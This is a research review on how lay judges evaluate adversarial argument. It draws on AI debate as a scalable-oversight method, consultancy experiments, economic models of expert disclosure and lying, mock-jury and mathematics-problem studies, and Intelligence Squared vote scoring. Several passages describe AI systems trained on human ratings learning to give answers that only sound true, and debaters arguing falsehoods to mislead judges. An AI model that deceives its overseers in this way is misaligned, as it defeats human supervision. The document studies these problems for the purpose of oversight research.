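# What human debates, deliberative polls and juries show about non-expert judges of adversarial argument

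## What would it mean for a lay judge to be right?

A lay judge is someone who must decide between two sides of a question without the expertise to settle it alone. A juror does this when two forensic scientists contradict each other, and so does a patient whose second medical opinion conflicts with the first. Often the two sides argue in front of the judge. This counts as adversarial argument when each side is assigned or motivated to win and can answer the other. Courts and debating societies have long relied on it, in the hope that each side will expose what the other would prefer to hide.

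Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the difficulty back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman calls the two-sided version the novice/2-expert problem, in which a novice with no opinions in the field worth relying on must decide which expert to believe. Some of what the experts say is exoteric, meaning that it lies outside the specialty and the novice may be able to check it. An example is the claim that a toxicologist testified to the opposite last year. Her account of how a compound damages the liver is esoteric, and the novice cannot check it. Much of an expert's case is esoteric, so the novice can seldom accept a conclusion on the strength of its proof and must instead infer from the exchange which expert knows more. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman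 treats this as inconclusive evidence, and warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge because skilled debaters and coached witnesses produce them too.

The same problem arises in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system gains only by winning. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one system might answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of dispute that two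 strong opponents thought decisive, and must be able to assess the point where it stops. The proposal, usually called AI debate, assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is so, honesty is the winning strategy, and training the systems to win also trains them to be honest.

That assumption concerns the judge as much as the debaters, because a refutation only defeats a lie if the judge recognizes it as one. Irving and colleagues treated whether judges can do this as an empirical question, and worried especially about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that would remove errors if the judge's ability were above some threshold and enlarge them if it were below. Nobody knew which side of the threshold people fall on, or whether a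 clean threshold exists. Evidence about human judges bears directly on this, and much of it comes from research unrelated to AI. Irving and colleagues pointed to the courtroom, where experts explain technical matters to jurors with no knowledge of the field.

Most of that evidence comes from three human settings. In a staged debate, speakers argue for and against a motion in front of an audience. The audience usually votes before and after, and organizers often award the win to the side that gained more votes. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answer a survey, read a briefing, hear competing experts, talk in moderated groups and then answer the survey again. Researchers compare the two sets of answers. A jury hears evidence from two opposing parties, each of which can cross-examine the other's witnesses, and then returns a verdict. Researchers can't rerun a real trial with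 different evidence, so they also use mock juries, in which participants decide a simulated case whose evidence the experimenter controls.

### Changing one's mind, knowing more and being right

Researchers in these settings have measured different things that are easy to confuse. Opinion shift is the change in a person's or an audience's stated view between votes taken before and after hearing the arguments. Knowledge is what a person can correctly report about the subject. Accuracy is the share of judgments that match an answer independently known to be right.

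Suppose 40 of 100 judges start with the right answer. Hearing an argument then moves 20 judges from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong beforehand | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Thirty-five people changed their minds, but accuracy rose by only 5 points. An organizer who published only the vote totals from before and after would report a swing of 5 points and miss most of the changes. If the other answer had been the true one, the same changes and the same totals would mean that accuracy fell from 60 percent to 55. The votes alone therefore can't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

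Real data can look much like this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after two AI systems argued over them. Among judges whose general views matched the scientific mainstream, 24.1 percent of sessions ended with a changed answer, with 15.5 percent going from wrong to right and 8.6 percent from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore rose by only 6.9 points, from 64.2 to 71.1 percent.

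Knowledge is separate from both. A person can learn a dozen facts from a debate and still weigh them badly, or learn a one-sided selection of facts and end up further from the truth. On a question with two possible answers, someone who has learned nothing will still be right about half the time. Many of the motions and policy questions that audiences and citizens consider also depend partly on values, so there is no independent answer to score their judgments against. Although knowledge is not the same as accuracy, a gain in knowledge may be the closest thing to accuracy that anyone can measure in those cases.

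A count of right and wrong verdicts does not distinguish a judge whose confidence in the truth fell from 55 percent to 45 from one whose confidence fell from 90 percent to 10. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) therefore asked judges for probabilities and scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round the judge requested. Before that deduction, a judge who gives the correct answer 90 percent scores about −0.15, one who gives it 50 percent scores −1, and one who gives it 10 percent scores about −3.3. This rule penalizes confident error far more than doubt, and judges score best on average when they report what they believe.

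Counting correct verdicts can also overrate someone who is hardly judging at all. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 80 percent accurate and catches no mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore scores AI judges separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. Each score, called F1, combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of answers of that kind that the judge identified. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.89 on the correct answers and zero on the incorrect ones, an average of 0.44. Similarly, if most defendants who reach trial are guilty, a jury that convicted everyone would be right most of the time.

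### Four standards of correctness

To count right verdicts, a researcher first needs some way of knowing which verdicts are right. Studies of lay judges have used four.

The cleanest standard is an answer the experimenter already knows. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories and gave the story to the debaters but not to the judge. The questions came from a collection in which readers with unlimited time had all found the answer, while most readers with only 45 seconds had missed it. With materials like these, researchers can measure accuracy directly and compare one procedure with another. But the judges began with almost no views of their own. In 91 percent of debates, their opening estimate lay between 45 and 55 percent. This helps isolate the effect of argument, but it is quite unlike a jury room or an election, where prior beliefs may strongly influence the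 decision.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out a deeper limit of testing debate on questions with known answers. People would want AI debate for questions that have no other source of truth, where nobody can measure whether it worked. Experimenters can test it only on questions they could answer without it, so extending the results to harder questions is an inference, however good the experiment.

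Using expert consensus as the correct answer lets researchers study subjects on which people hold strong views. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* calls an answer agreed within a field "only approximate truth", though good enough for an informative experiment. If the experts are mistaken, a judge who sees through the error counts as wrong. Consensus is the strongest evidence when the experts had some independent way of reaching it. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers adopt whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own credibility.

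A third approach varies the quality of the evidence and tests whether jurors respond to the difference, so it doesn't need a right answer. In *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a written transcript of a simulated trial in which the defence expert had used better or worse methods. The prosecution offered no opposing expert, a standard one, or one who addressed the first expert's methodology. If an opposing expert lowers jurors' trust in the flawed testimony but leaves their trust in the sound testimony mostly intact, they have become better at telling good evidence from bad, which is called sensitization. If trust falls equally for both, they have become more skeptical in general. An experimenter who tested only the flawed version would see the same drop either way and might well mistake the skepticism for learning. Even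 clear sensitization wouldn't show how often jurors would reach the right verdict in a real case, where the evidence may be incomplete or false in ways that no one has arranged.

For real trials, researchers have mostly had to compare the jury with someone better informed, usually the presiding judge, who reports how they would have decided. But judge and jury can agree often without being right often. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) does not treat the judge's opinion as a gold standard, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is p² + (1 − p)². This gives 82 percent agreement if each is right 90 percent of the time, and also if each is right only 10 percent of the time. Nobody thinks courts do that badly,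 but ruling it out takes evidence other than the agreement rate. The errors are also unlikely to be independent in practice, because judge and jury live in the same community and hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar on the stand can mislead both.

Spencer also distinguishes two senses of a correct verdict. A verdict is correct on the procedural view if the jury properly applies the legal standard to the evidence it heard. It is correct on what Spencer calls the omniscient view if an impartial observer with complete information would reach the same verdict. If the evidence against a guilty defendant is thin, an acquittal is procedurally correct but wrong on the omniscient view. The distinction is also useful outside courts, because a lay judge can reason faultlessly from what the two sides presented and still be wrong if neither presented the fact that mattered. Choosing better judges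 would not fix that kind of error, though better advocates might.

### Compared with what?

An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, and chance is often the wrong one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories, each with two possible answers. People who saw only the question and the answers chose correctly 60 percent of the time. Measuring the benefit of an argument against the 50 percent expected by chance would therefore overstate it by ten percentage points.

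A separate no-argument group of this sort shows what people would have said anyway, but not who changed their mind, because nobody in it heard the argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead used each judge's prior belief as the baseline, asking for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. They also chose judges so that roughly half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, which let them count both corrections and corruptions. However, people who have just committed themselves to an answer may be slower to abandon it, and the final percentage from a balanced sample is a poor guide to how an ordinary crowd would do.

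Neither baseline isolates the effect of having a second side. A judge might improve simply because someone knowledgeable explained the question, which one adviser could do. Studies of AI debate therefore usually compare it with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. The judge sees two answers, one right and one wrong, and talks with a single adviser who has an equal chance of being assigned to argue for either. A judge who always believes the consultant, or never does, will therefore be right half the time. The judge may ask questions and decides when to stop. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's text limit so that a round of consultancy could hold as much argument as a round of debate.

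They meant the design as a worst case. Developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings, and if the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, the systems learn to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are. Making a consultant defend the wrong answer half the time makes that danger visible. Elasky and colleagues object that the design can make the baseline artificially weak, since the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given. They prefer open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it reached.

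The choice matters because people already often rely on a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. But the even odds of a right or wrong answer come from the experiment's design. If a model is right nine times in ten, a user who always accepts its answers will be too, and a second AI system arguing the other side would have to improve on that. When debate beats consultancy with assigned answers, the result therefore reflects both the benefit of hearing a critic and the harm done by an adviser who has to argue for a falsehood half the time.

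## Does competition between experts help when the right answer is known?

Economists have long asked what a second, opposed expert adds. In some of their models, a judge who knows nothing about the subject still decides correctly, while in others the judge should ignore both experts. The result depends mainly on whether an expert can lie.

### Advocates who can hide evidence but not forge it

In a disclosure model, an advocate may withhold evidence but cannot invent it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) uses this assumption to show that rival parties do not always bring out everything relevant between them, contrary to common belief. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need to know the subject beforehand, or to think about why each party disclosed what it did.

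Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a collapsed wall. An inspection report counts 3 points for the homeowner, and a photograph counts 1. A soil survey counts 2 points for the builder, and an email in which the homeowner refused deeper foundations counts 4. The full record therefore favours the builder by 6 points to 4. If only the homeowner's lawyer speaks, he produces the report and the photograph, and a judge who takes the evidence at face value finds for the homeowner by 4 points to 0. If the builder's lawyer speaks too, she produces the survey and the email, and the judge finds for the builder. Every document helps one side or the other, so one of the lawyers always has a reason to produce it, and the judge only has to add up the points.

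Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' motives. Such a judge would notice that nobody had mentioned the soil and assume that the survey was as bad for the homeowner as it could be. A homeowner's lawyer who expects this does better to produce a mildly damaging survey than to let the judge assume the worst, so the judge might not need the builder's lawyer. Few lay judges fit that description, and a juror who has never heard of soil surveys will not notice that one is missing.

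The example also shows how easily the result can fail. If the homeowner has the only copy of the email, the builder's lawyer cannot produce it, and the homeowner wins by 4 to 2. If the judge sees all four documents but gives the email 1 point when it deserves 4, the homeowner wins by 4 to 3. In the original example, the judge is naive about motives but understands each document perfectly. Goldman's novice cannot understand the experts that well, because much of what they say is esoteric, so full disclosure would not be enough.

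Producing and disclosing evidence also takes money and effort. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, as a result, one side may disclose less because it expects the other to disclose more, and an additional advocate can then leave the judge worse off. The judge can also learn less when the advocates choose which tests to run. In an example from *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), two rivals can choose only from a limited set of tests. Each picks an uninformative one because that gives the opponent nothing to exploit, and the judge learns less than either rival would have revealed alone.

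In the laboratory, disclosure seems to increase with competition but remains incomplete. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, recruited 173 participants and gave each sender a number from 1 to 5, which the sender could reveal or withhold but not misstate. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed a high number, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Receivers who always assumed the worst would treat silence as a 1, so any sender with a 2 or more should reveal it. With one sender per receiver, senders revealed a 2 only 25 percent of the time and a 3 only 71 percent. When two senders competed to be the receiver's preferred choice, these rates rose to 41 and 85 percent. Receivers did not get significantly better at guessing silent senders' numbers, but they earned more on average because they had to guess less often, much as Milgrom and Roberts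 would lead one to expect. However, each of Sheth's senders had a separate number, so they were not arguing over a single fact.

### Advocates who can say anything

A cheap-talk model drops the ban on lying. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the judge cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies one informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. It looks for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which neither person would gain by changing only their own. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect tells the listener at most which of several ranges the truth falls in. A mechanic who likes large bills might credibly tell a customer that a repair is "minor" or "major", but the customer would have no reason to believe an exact estimate.

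If an expert's interests directly oppose the judge's, even vague statements lose their value. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, consider a judge choosing between answers "a" and "b" with advice from two experts who both know which is right. One expert gains if the judge is right and the other gains if the judge is wrong, but the judge doesn't know which expert is which. If the experts disagree, she has no reason to prefer either. She can't rely on agreement either, even though one expert is on her side, because if judges trusted agreement, the hostile expert would always disagree. In theory she should ignore both and work out the answer alone. Letting the experts argue should not change this, because the hostile expert can argue for a wrong answer as easily as state one. Boudreau and McCubbins allowed one exception, which turned out to be important. A reason may be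 so clear that the judge can check it for herself.

Most real experts fall somewhere between these models, because they can lie but risk a perjury charge or a damaged reputation. Suppose a judge should approve a project if its true value is above zero. An advocate gains $100 if the project is approved, whatever its true value, and loses $5 for each point by which he exaggerates that value. He will therefore never exaggerate by more than 20 points. A judge who knows this can demand a reported value of at least 20, which the advocate can profitably reach exactly when the true value is above zero. The judge then always decides correctly, even with only one biased adviser. If she demanded only 10, she would also approve bad projects with true values down to −10.

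Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, used a model of this kind to ask when the judge gains from also hearing an opponent, who can expose the advocate's exaggerations but can add distortions of his own. They found that a sufficiently skeptical judge may do better with only the advocate. However, models like this have many equilibria, and it is uncertain which one people would settle into. Sanesi and Vaccari used the same rule to choose an equilibrium in both the one-advocate and two-advocate cases. Under that rule, the judge gains from hearing the opponent if the two advocates are evenly matched, or if the opponent would lose enough by lying. The more he would lose, the fewer mistakes he causes, and he still restrains the advocate.

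### A test with mathematics problems

Legal scholars have also argued for over a century about whether opposing experts inform jurors or confuse them. Boudreau and McCubbins count Milgrom and Roberts, Lipman and Seppi (1995), and Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) among those who concluded that courtroom competition can reveal the truth. To test this on questions with known answers, Boudreau and McCubbins gave 324 undergraduates problems from the SAT, the American college admission test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Students gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for a blank.

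A control group worked alone. In the other conditions, the experimenter picked two students at random before each problem and showed them the correct answer. These two were the experts, and the rest, usually 11 students, were the judges. One expert gained 50 cents for every judge who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every judge who answered wrongly, and the other expert's payments were the reverse. The judges knew that the experts were adversaries but not which one was paid for correct answers. Partitions kept the experts anonymous, and the experimenter changed them for each problem so that nobody could build a reputation.

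In the basic condition, each expert simply stated an answer, true or false. Boudreau and McCubbins then varied this in several ways:

- **Reasons.** The experts took turns, with up to three opportunities each to give a reason for the answer they were recommending. They could pick from a short menu of correct and incorrect reasons or write their own, and could respond to each other but not switch answers. The judges then read a transcript. In one version each contribution cost the expert $1.
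- **Penalties.** An expert who lied lost $1, $5 or $15.
- **Verification.** The experimenter checked the statements, either always or with a 50 percent chance, and replaced any false answer with the true one before the judges heard it. In some versions an expert caught lying also paid $1 or $2.

A $15 penalty for lying makes honesty the better choice for the hostile expert, whatever the judges do. If he lies and fools all 11 judges, he earns $5.50 but pays $15, a net loss of $9.50. If he tells the truth and all 11 answer correctly, he loses only $5.50. With a $1 penalty, a successful lie could still earn him $4.50.

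The table below gives Boudreau and McCubbins's estimates for the main conditions. Honesty figures are relative to the basic condition, and correct-answer figures are relative to students working alone.

| Condition | Change in chance that an expert tells the truth | Change in chance that a judge answers correctly (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | – | +14 points (0 to 28) |
| Reasons, free | No significant change | +44 (33 to 56) |
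| Reasons, $1 each | No significant change | +43 (32 to 54) |
| $1 penalty for lying | +41 points | +51 (43 to 60) |
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 (50 to 63) |
| 50% chance of verification | No significant change | +23 (8 to 39) |
| 50% chance of verification, $1 if caught | +41 | +46 (36 to 55) |
| Certain verification | No significant change | +54 (47 to 62) |

The interval for competition alone just touches zero, so the evidence that it helped is weak. Boudreau and McCubbins write in their abstract that competition "induces enough truth telling to allow jurors to improve their decisions", but in their results section that competition by itself "tends not to help". Their tables fit the second description better. Judges in the basic condition earned about 6 cents more per problem than students working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The corresponding estimate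 for correct answers was significant in the regression, but only marginally significant when converted into a change in probability.

The limited benefit of competition came mainly from problems on which both experts told the truth. Hearing two true statements raised a judge's chance of answering correctly by 37 percentage points, and without those cases the effect of competition alone was no longer significant. The judges seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were being honest. Theory did not support this assumption, but it worked because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. The benefit still depended on some hostile experts telling the truth when they could have lied. An opponent who understood that judges trusted agreement would contradict the honest expert every time, so judges could not count on this benefit against practised advocates.

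When the experts had to give reasons, the hostile ones always lied and the friendly ones always told the truth, so the judges faced a contradiction on every problem. They could no longer use agreement between the experts as a guide, yet their chance of answering correctly rose by more than 40 points. The improvement must have come from the reasons themselves. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that argument can inform a lay judge, since nothing had made the experts more trustworthy.

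Penalties instead made the experts more honest. Even a $1 penalty was enough, although an expert could still have made money by lying. One reason Boudreau and McCubbins suggest is that most judges would solve an easy problem anyway, so a lie might cost the expert a dollar for little gain. The threat of verification alone did not make experts significantly more truthful, since they lost nothing by being corrected. Some errors in studies like these have nothing to do with the quality of the advice. When verification was certain, the judges received the right answer even if the expert had lied, but some still got the problem wrong. Boudreau and McCubbins learned from participants that the causes were boredom, mistakes and curiosity. In an earlier experiment by Boudreau, students answered only 83 percent of problems correctly even though the experimenter guaranteed that the expert's statement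 was true.

The figures for correct answers probably overstate how much some of the conditions helped. Boudreau and McCubbins counted a blank as incorrect, so a student who guessed at random instead of leaving a blank would get more answers right without judging any better. Earnings are harder to inflate, because a random guess gains nothing on average. With a 50 percent chance of verification, students were 23 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than the control group but earned less than 1 cent more per problem. Free reasons raised earnings by 13 cents per problem, and certain verification raised them by 24 cents. Reasons look about four-fifths as useful as certain verification when measured by correct answers, but only about half as useful when measured by earnings. A likely explanation is that the arguments encouraged many students to answer problems they would have skipped,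 and that some of them chose the wrong side.

### Who benefits, and on which problems?

Averages can't show whether expert argument helps the people who need it most. A second article on the same experiments, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), separates students with SAT mathematics scores above the median from those below it. It also separates the problems that most of the control group answered correctly from those that most did not. The table shows estimated earnings per problem, in cents. The estimates come from a statistical model, so a few exceed the 50-cent maximum a student could earn.

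| Condition | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Answers only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Reasons, $1 each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Certain verification | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Competition alone did not help the weaker students. With a $15 penalty they did as well as the stronger ones, as expected, since anyone could then safely copy the experts' answer. Boudreau and McCubbins report that exchanging reasons also closed the gap, but the evidence for this is less convincing. The stronger students earned 7 cents more than the weaker ones when working alone, and both groups earned 18 cents more after reading free reasons, so the gap stayed the same. It was no longer statistically significant, but only because the estimate had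 become less precise. The reasons left weaker students well ahead of stronger students who had worked alone, but did not make the two groups equal. "Weaker" is also relative here, since some of these students had scored higher than 87 percent of test takers nationwide.

Hearing reasons greatly increased judges' earnings on easy problems, but on hard ones they earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents with bare answers. Both were better than the 2 cents that students earned alone, but there was no sign that the arguments had added anything. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasoning was too difficult for most judges to follow, or that the exchange degenerated into accusations of lying. Penalties and guaranteed verification still helped on hard problems, because a judge who trusts an answer doesn't have to understand it.

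This pattern fits the exception in the theory. A reason helps if the judge can check it, and students can check reasons more easily when the problem is easy. The pattern also suggests a limit on how much debate can improve accuracy. Two experts can help a lay judge answer a question by breaking it into steps, but if the decisive step is still too hard, the judge has only their confident, contradictory claims to go on.

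### What can a mathematics problem stand for?

Boudreau and McCubbins chose mathematics because the right answer is beyond dispute, which it almost never is in a trial. They argue that the task otherwise resembles a juror's, since jurors hear statistical and technical evidence, bring some knowledge of their own, and often have little personally at stake. These are good reasons for the choice, but argument is also unusually likely to help with a mathematics problem. People who cannot find a solution in a minute can often recognize one when they see it, and everything they need is on the page. The truth of a claim that a chemical caused a cancer, by contrast, depends on studies the juror has not read and methods the juror has not learned, so a clear explanation may be just as easy to produce for the false side as for the true one.

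The experts in the laboratory also knew the answer for certain, whereas real experts may disagree sincerely and may both be wrong. The liars were beginners, students who had learned of their role shortly before and had a short list of bad reasons to draw on. A professional advocate might have months to prepare a misleading case. But the honest experts were beginners too, so the experiment doesn't show whether more skilful advocates on both sides would have made the judges more or less accurate.

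Penalties and verification raise a different difficulty, because somebody has to know the truth to apply them. The experimenter needed an answer key to fine liars and replace false statements, and anyone with an answer key does not need a judge. These conditions therefore measure how much a trustworthy expert helps, but they do not show how to find one when the answer is unknown. Courts and researchers have to check smaller things instead. A lawyer can confront a witness with an earlier statement, as in the mock-jury studies of cross-examination, and some AI debates let the judge confirm that a quotation appears in the source. The mathematics experiments did not test whether such checks can substitute for an answer key.

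### One expert or two?

Boudreau and McCubbins compared two competing experts with none, so their results can't show what the second expert contributed. Later experiments have compared two experts with one, and the results have mostly been discouraging.

The experiment in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) is the closest to a courtroom. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100 and showed it to two senders. A decision maker then guessed whether the number was positive or negative. One sender always wanted the guess to be positive and the other negative, and the decision maker knew this. A sender could report a false number but paid a penalty proportional to the size of the lie. In one condition only one sender reported, and in the other both did.

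Decision makers were no better informed with two reports than with one. They believed some exaggerations and dismissed some honest reports. Each sender who faced an opponent misled the decision maker less often than a lone sender did, but the two together spent about twice as much on lying as a lone sender.

Experiments in which lying carried no penalty have given similar results. *The limited value of a second opinion* (Minozzi and Woon, 2019) reports that decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether the advisers' interests were aligned or opposed. The advisers exaggerated, but the decision makers recognized this and discounted what they heard, and they learned more from a single adviser than theory had predicted. This may explain why the second adviser added so little. A buyer who knows that a seller wants a high price can mark down the seller's estimate without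 consulting anyone else. Boudreau and McCubbins's judges could not do this because they did not know which expert was trying to mislead them.

Results from other designs are more mixed. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders had private information about their own preferences, so the receiver could not be sure how far to discount what each one said. The senders exaggerated more and more over time, until communication broke down. Albertazzi and colleagues describe an experiment by Agranov and others (2023) in which competing sellers lied more often and buyers became more credulous, leaving everyone worse off.

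Two advisers can inform a listener better than one when the question has more than one dimension. For example, an adviser may be biased about how much a city should spend but have no reason to mislead anyone about where the money is most needed. The listener can then believe each adviser on the dimension where that adviser is reliable. Albertazzi and colleagues report that Lai and others (2015) found more information passing with two advisers than with one in such a setting. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, also tested several advisers and dimensions. In theory the listener could have learned everything, but this happened only in particular settings, and listeners usually learned only part.

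These experiments mostly examine what people report rather than how well they argue. In Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment, senders could send only a number. They could not explain it or point out a flaw in the other side's report, although rebuttal is the main thing an opponent is supposed to contribute. Boudreau and McCubbins allowed rebuttal but had no condition in which a single expert gave reasons. Experiments comparing AI debate with consultancy include both rebuttal and a single expert who gives reasons.

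## How far do staged debates move an audience, and what does the vote measure?

Public debates include the rebuttal that most of those laboratory experiments left out. Intelligence Squared US, now named Open to Debate, has held them since 2006 in what it calls the Oxford style. Audience members first vote for or against a motion, or say they are undecided. The speakers make opening remarks, question each other with a moderator's help, take questions from the floor and close with two minutes each. The audience then votes again, and the side that has gained more percentage points wins. The organizers withhold the first result until the end, according to Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*

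In one debate, on whether globalization had undermined America's working class, the share of the audience voting against the motion rose from 45 to 61 percent. The 16-point rise is only the net gain, and some of the new opponents may have been undecided before the debate. It therefore doesn't show that 16 percent of the audience changed their minds, which is how Open to Debate interprets it.

A swing of that size is large for the series but not rare. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, analysed 119 debates and measured how the split between the two sides changed, excluding undecided voters. On average, opinion moved 10.3 points towards the winner. The median was 15.3 points for motions about science and technology and only 7.6 for motions about politics. The largest swing, 46 points, went to the motion "Men Are Finished". Drutman suggests that audiences know least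 about scientific and technical subjects and have fewer party loyalties to fall back on when judging them.

The average shift towards the winner will be above zero even if the debates do nothing, because the winner is whichever side gained. If 300 people start evenly split and each has a one-in-five chance of switching at random, the switches in the two directions will seldom cancel exactly, and one side will gain about 2 points on average. Ten points is too much for random switching alone to explain, so something in these evenings does move people's votes. Drutman's figures stop in 2016, but the series is still running, with a record 16 live events in 2025 according to Open to Debate's *Standing Up for Real Debate*.

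### What the scoring rewards

Since 2012 the organizers have also recorded how many people moved between each pair of positions. O'Connell, in *Winning a Debate*, gathered the results of 88 debates to see whether the official score identifies the more persuasive side. An example from a contributor to the website StackExchange shows why it may not. The vote on a motion goes from 20 percent for, 60 against and 20 undecided to 30 for, 40 against and 30 undecided. Here is one way that could happen in an audience of 100, with the example's percentages rounded to whole people.

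| | For afterwards | Against afterwards | Undecided afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For beforehand | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| Against beforehand | 17 | 26 | 17 | 60 |
| Undecided beforehand | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Total after | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The "for" side wins easily on the official score because it gained 10 points while the "against" side lost 20. But the "against" side converted 35 percent of its opponents (7 of 20), while the "for" side converted 28 percent (17 of 60). The "against" side also won over slightly more of the undecided. It lost because it started with three times as many supporters who could leave.

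The totals would be the same if ten people moved from "against" to "for", ten moved from "against" to "undecided", and nobody else moved. Then 20 people would have changed position instead of 60, and the "against" side would have persuaded no one.

O'Connell therefore tried a second score, under which a side wins only if it converted a larger share of its opponents than the other side did and also won a larger share of the undecided. The two scores usually don't conflict, but in six debates they gave opposite winners.

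| Motion | Official winner | Winner on conversion rates | For / against / undecided before (%) | Change in "for" (points) | Change in "against" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe spaces are dangerous (2018) | Against | For | 57 / 25 / 18 | −1 | +10 |
| Preserve net neutrality (2018) | Against | For | 60 / 23 / 17 | 0 | +8 |
| Legalize assisted suicide (2014) | Against | For | 63 / 11 / 26 | +4 | +11 |
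| Break up the big banks (2013) | Against | For | 35 / 19 / 46 | +13 | +20 |
| Cutting the Pentagon's budget helps America's enemies (2013) | For | Against | 20 / 58 / 22 | +9 | +8 |
| The Republican Party must move to the center or die (2013) | Against | For | 63 / 14 / 23 | +2 | +14 |

In every one of these debates, the side that started with less support officially won. The safe-spaces debate shows why. The "for" side started with 57 percent of the audience, and its opponents with 25 percent. It converted 44 percent of its opponents, which added 11 points to its share of the audience, but lost 26 percent of its own supporters to them, which took away about 15.

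Leaving aside undecided voters, if each side converts the same fraction *c* of the other's supporters, a side that starts with a share *p* ends with *p* + *c*(1 − 2*p*). With 70 percent support and a conversion rate of 10 percent, the favourite drops to 66 percent and loses even though the two teams were equally persuasive. To hold its 70 percent, it would have to convert opponents at more than twice the rate at which it lost supporters. The economist Bryan Caplan, after winning such a debate, noted in Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* that a speaker whose position has no supporters at the start cannot lose.

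Favourites do seem to suffer. The "for" side began with at least 60 percent in seven of the debates in O'Connell's collection, and it lost six of them. In three of those six, on net neutrality, assisted suicide and the Republican Party, it had the better conversion rates. But seven debates are very few, and if each had been a coin toss, the "for" side would have lost six or more about one time in sixteen. O'Connell also compared the 11 debates that began with at least 55 percent in favour with the rest, and found a difference in the "for" side's gains that chance would produce less than once in two hundred times. But O'Connell chose that dividing line after looking at the data, and "against" sides that began far ahead showed no similar weakness.

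Neither alternative to the official score is obviously fairer. Counting only the final vote would mostly measure the views the audience arrived with. O'Connell found that the side that began ahead also finished ahead in all but a few debates. Conversion rates have the opposite bias from the official score, since sides that began with at least half the audience nearly always won by that measure. In most debates in the series, each side starts with between 20 and 50 percent of the audience, and O'Connell found no strong bias in the official score within that range.

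### Do audiences drift towards an even split?

The series' early results looked more lopsided. The economist Robin Hanson compiled results from the first 27 debates and reported in *Why Refuse To Debate* (Overcoming Bias) that the less popular side almost always gained. Another economist, Alex Tabarrok, used the same data in *Debating Economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2009) and found the pattern hard to reconcile with rational listeners. If the teams are evenly matched on average, an audience that starts 30 percent in favour should also end 30 percent in favour on average. Any one debate may shift opinion up or down, but listeners who could predict the direction should already have changed their views.

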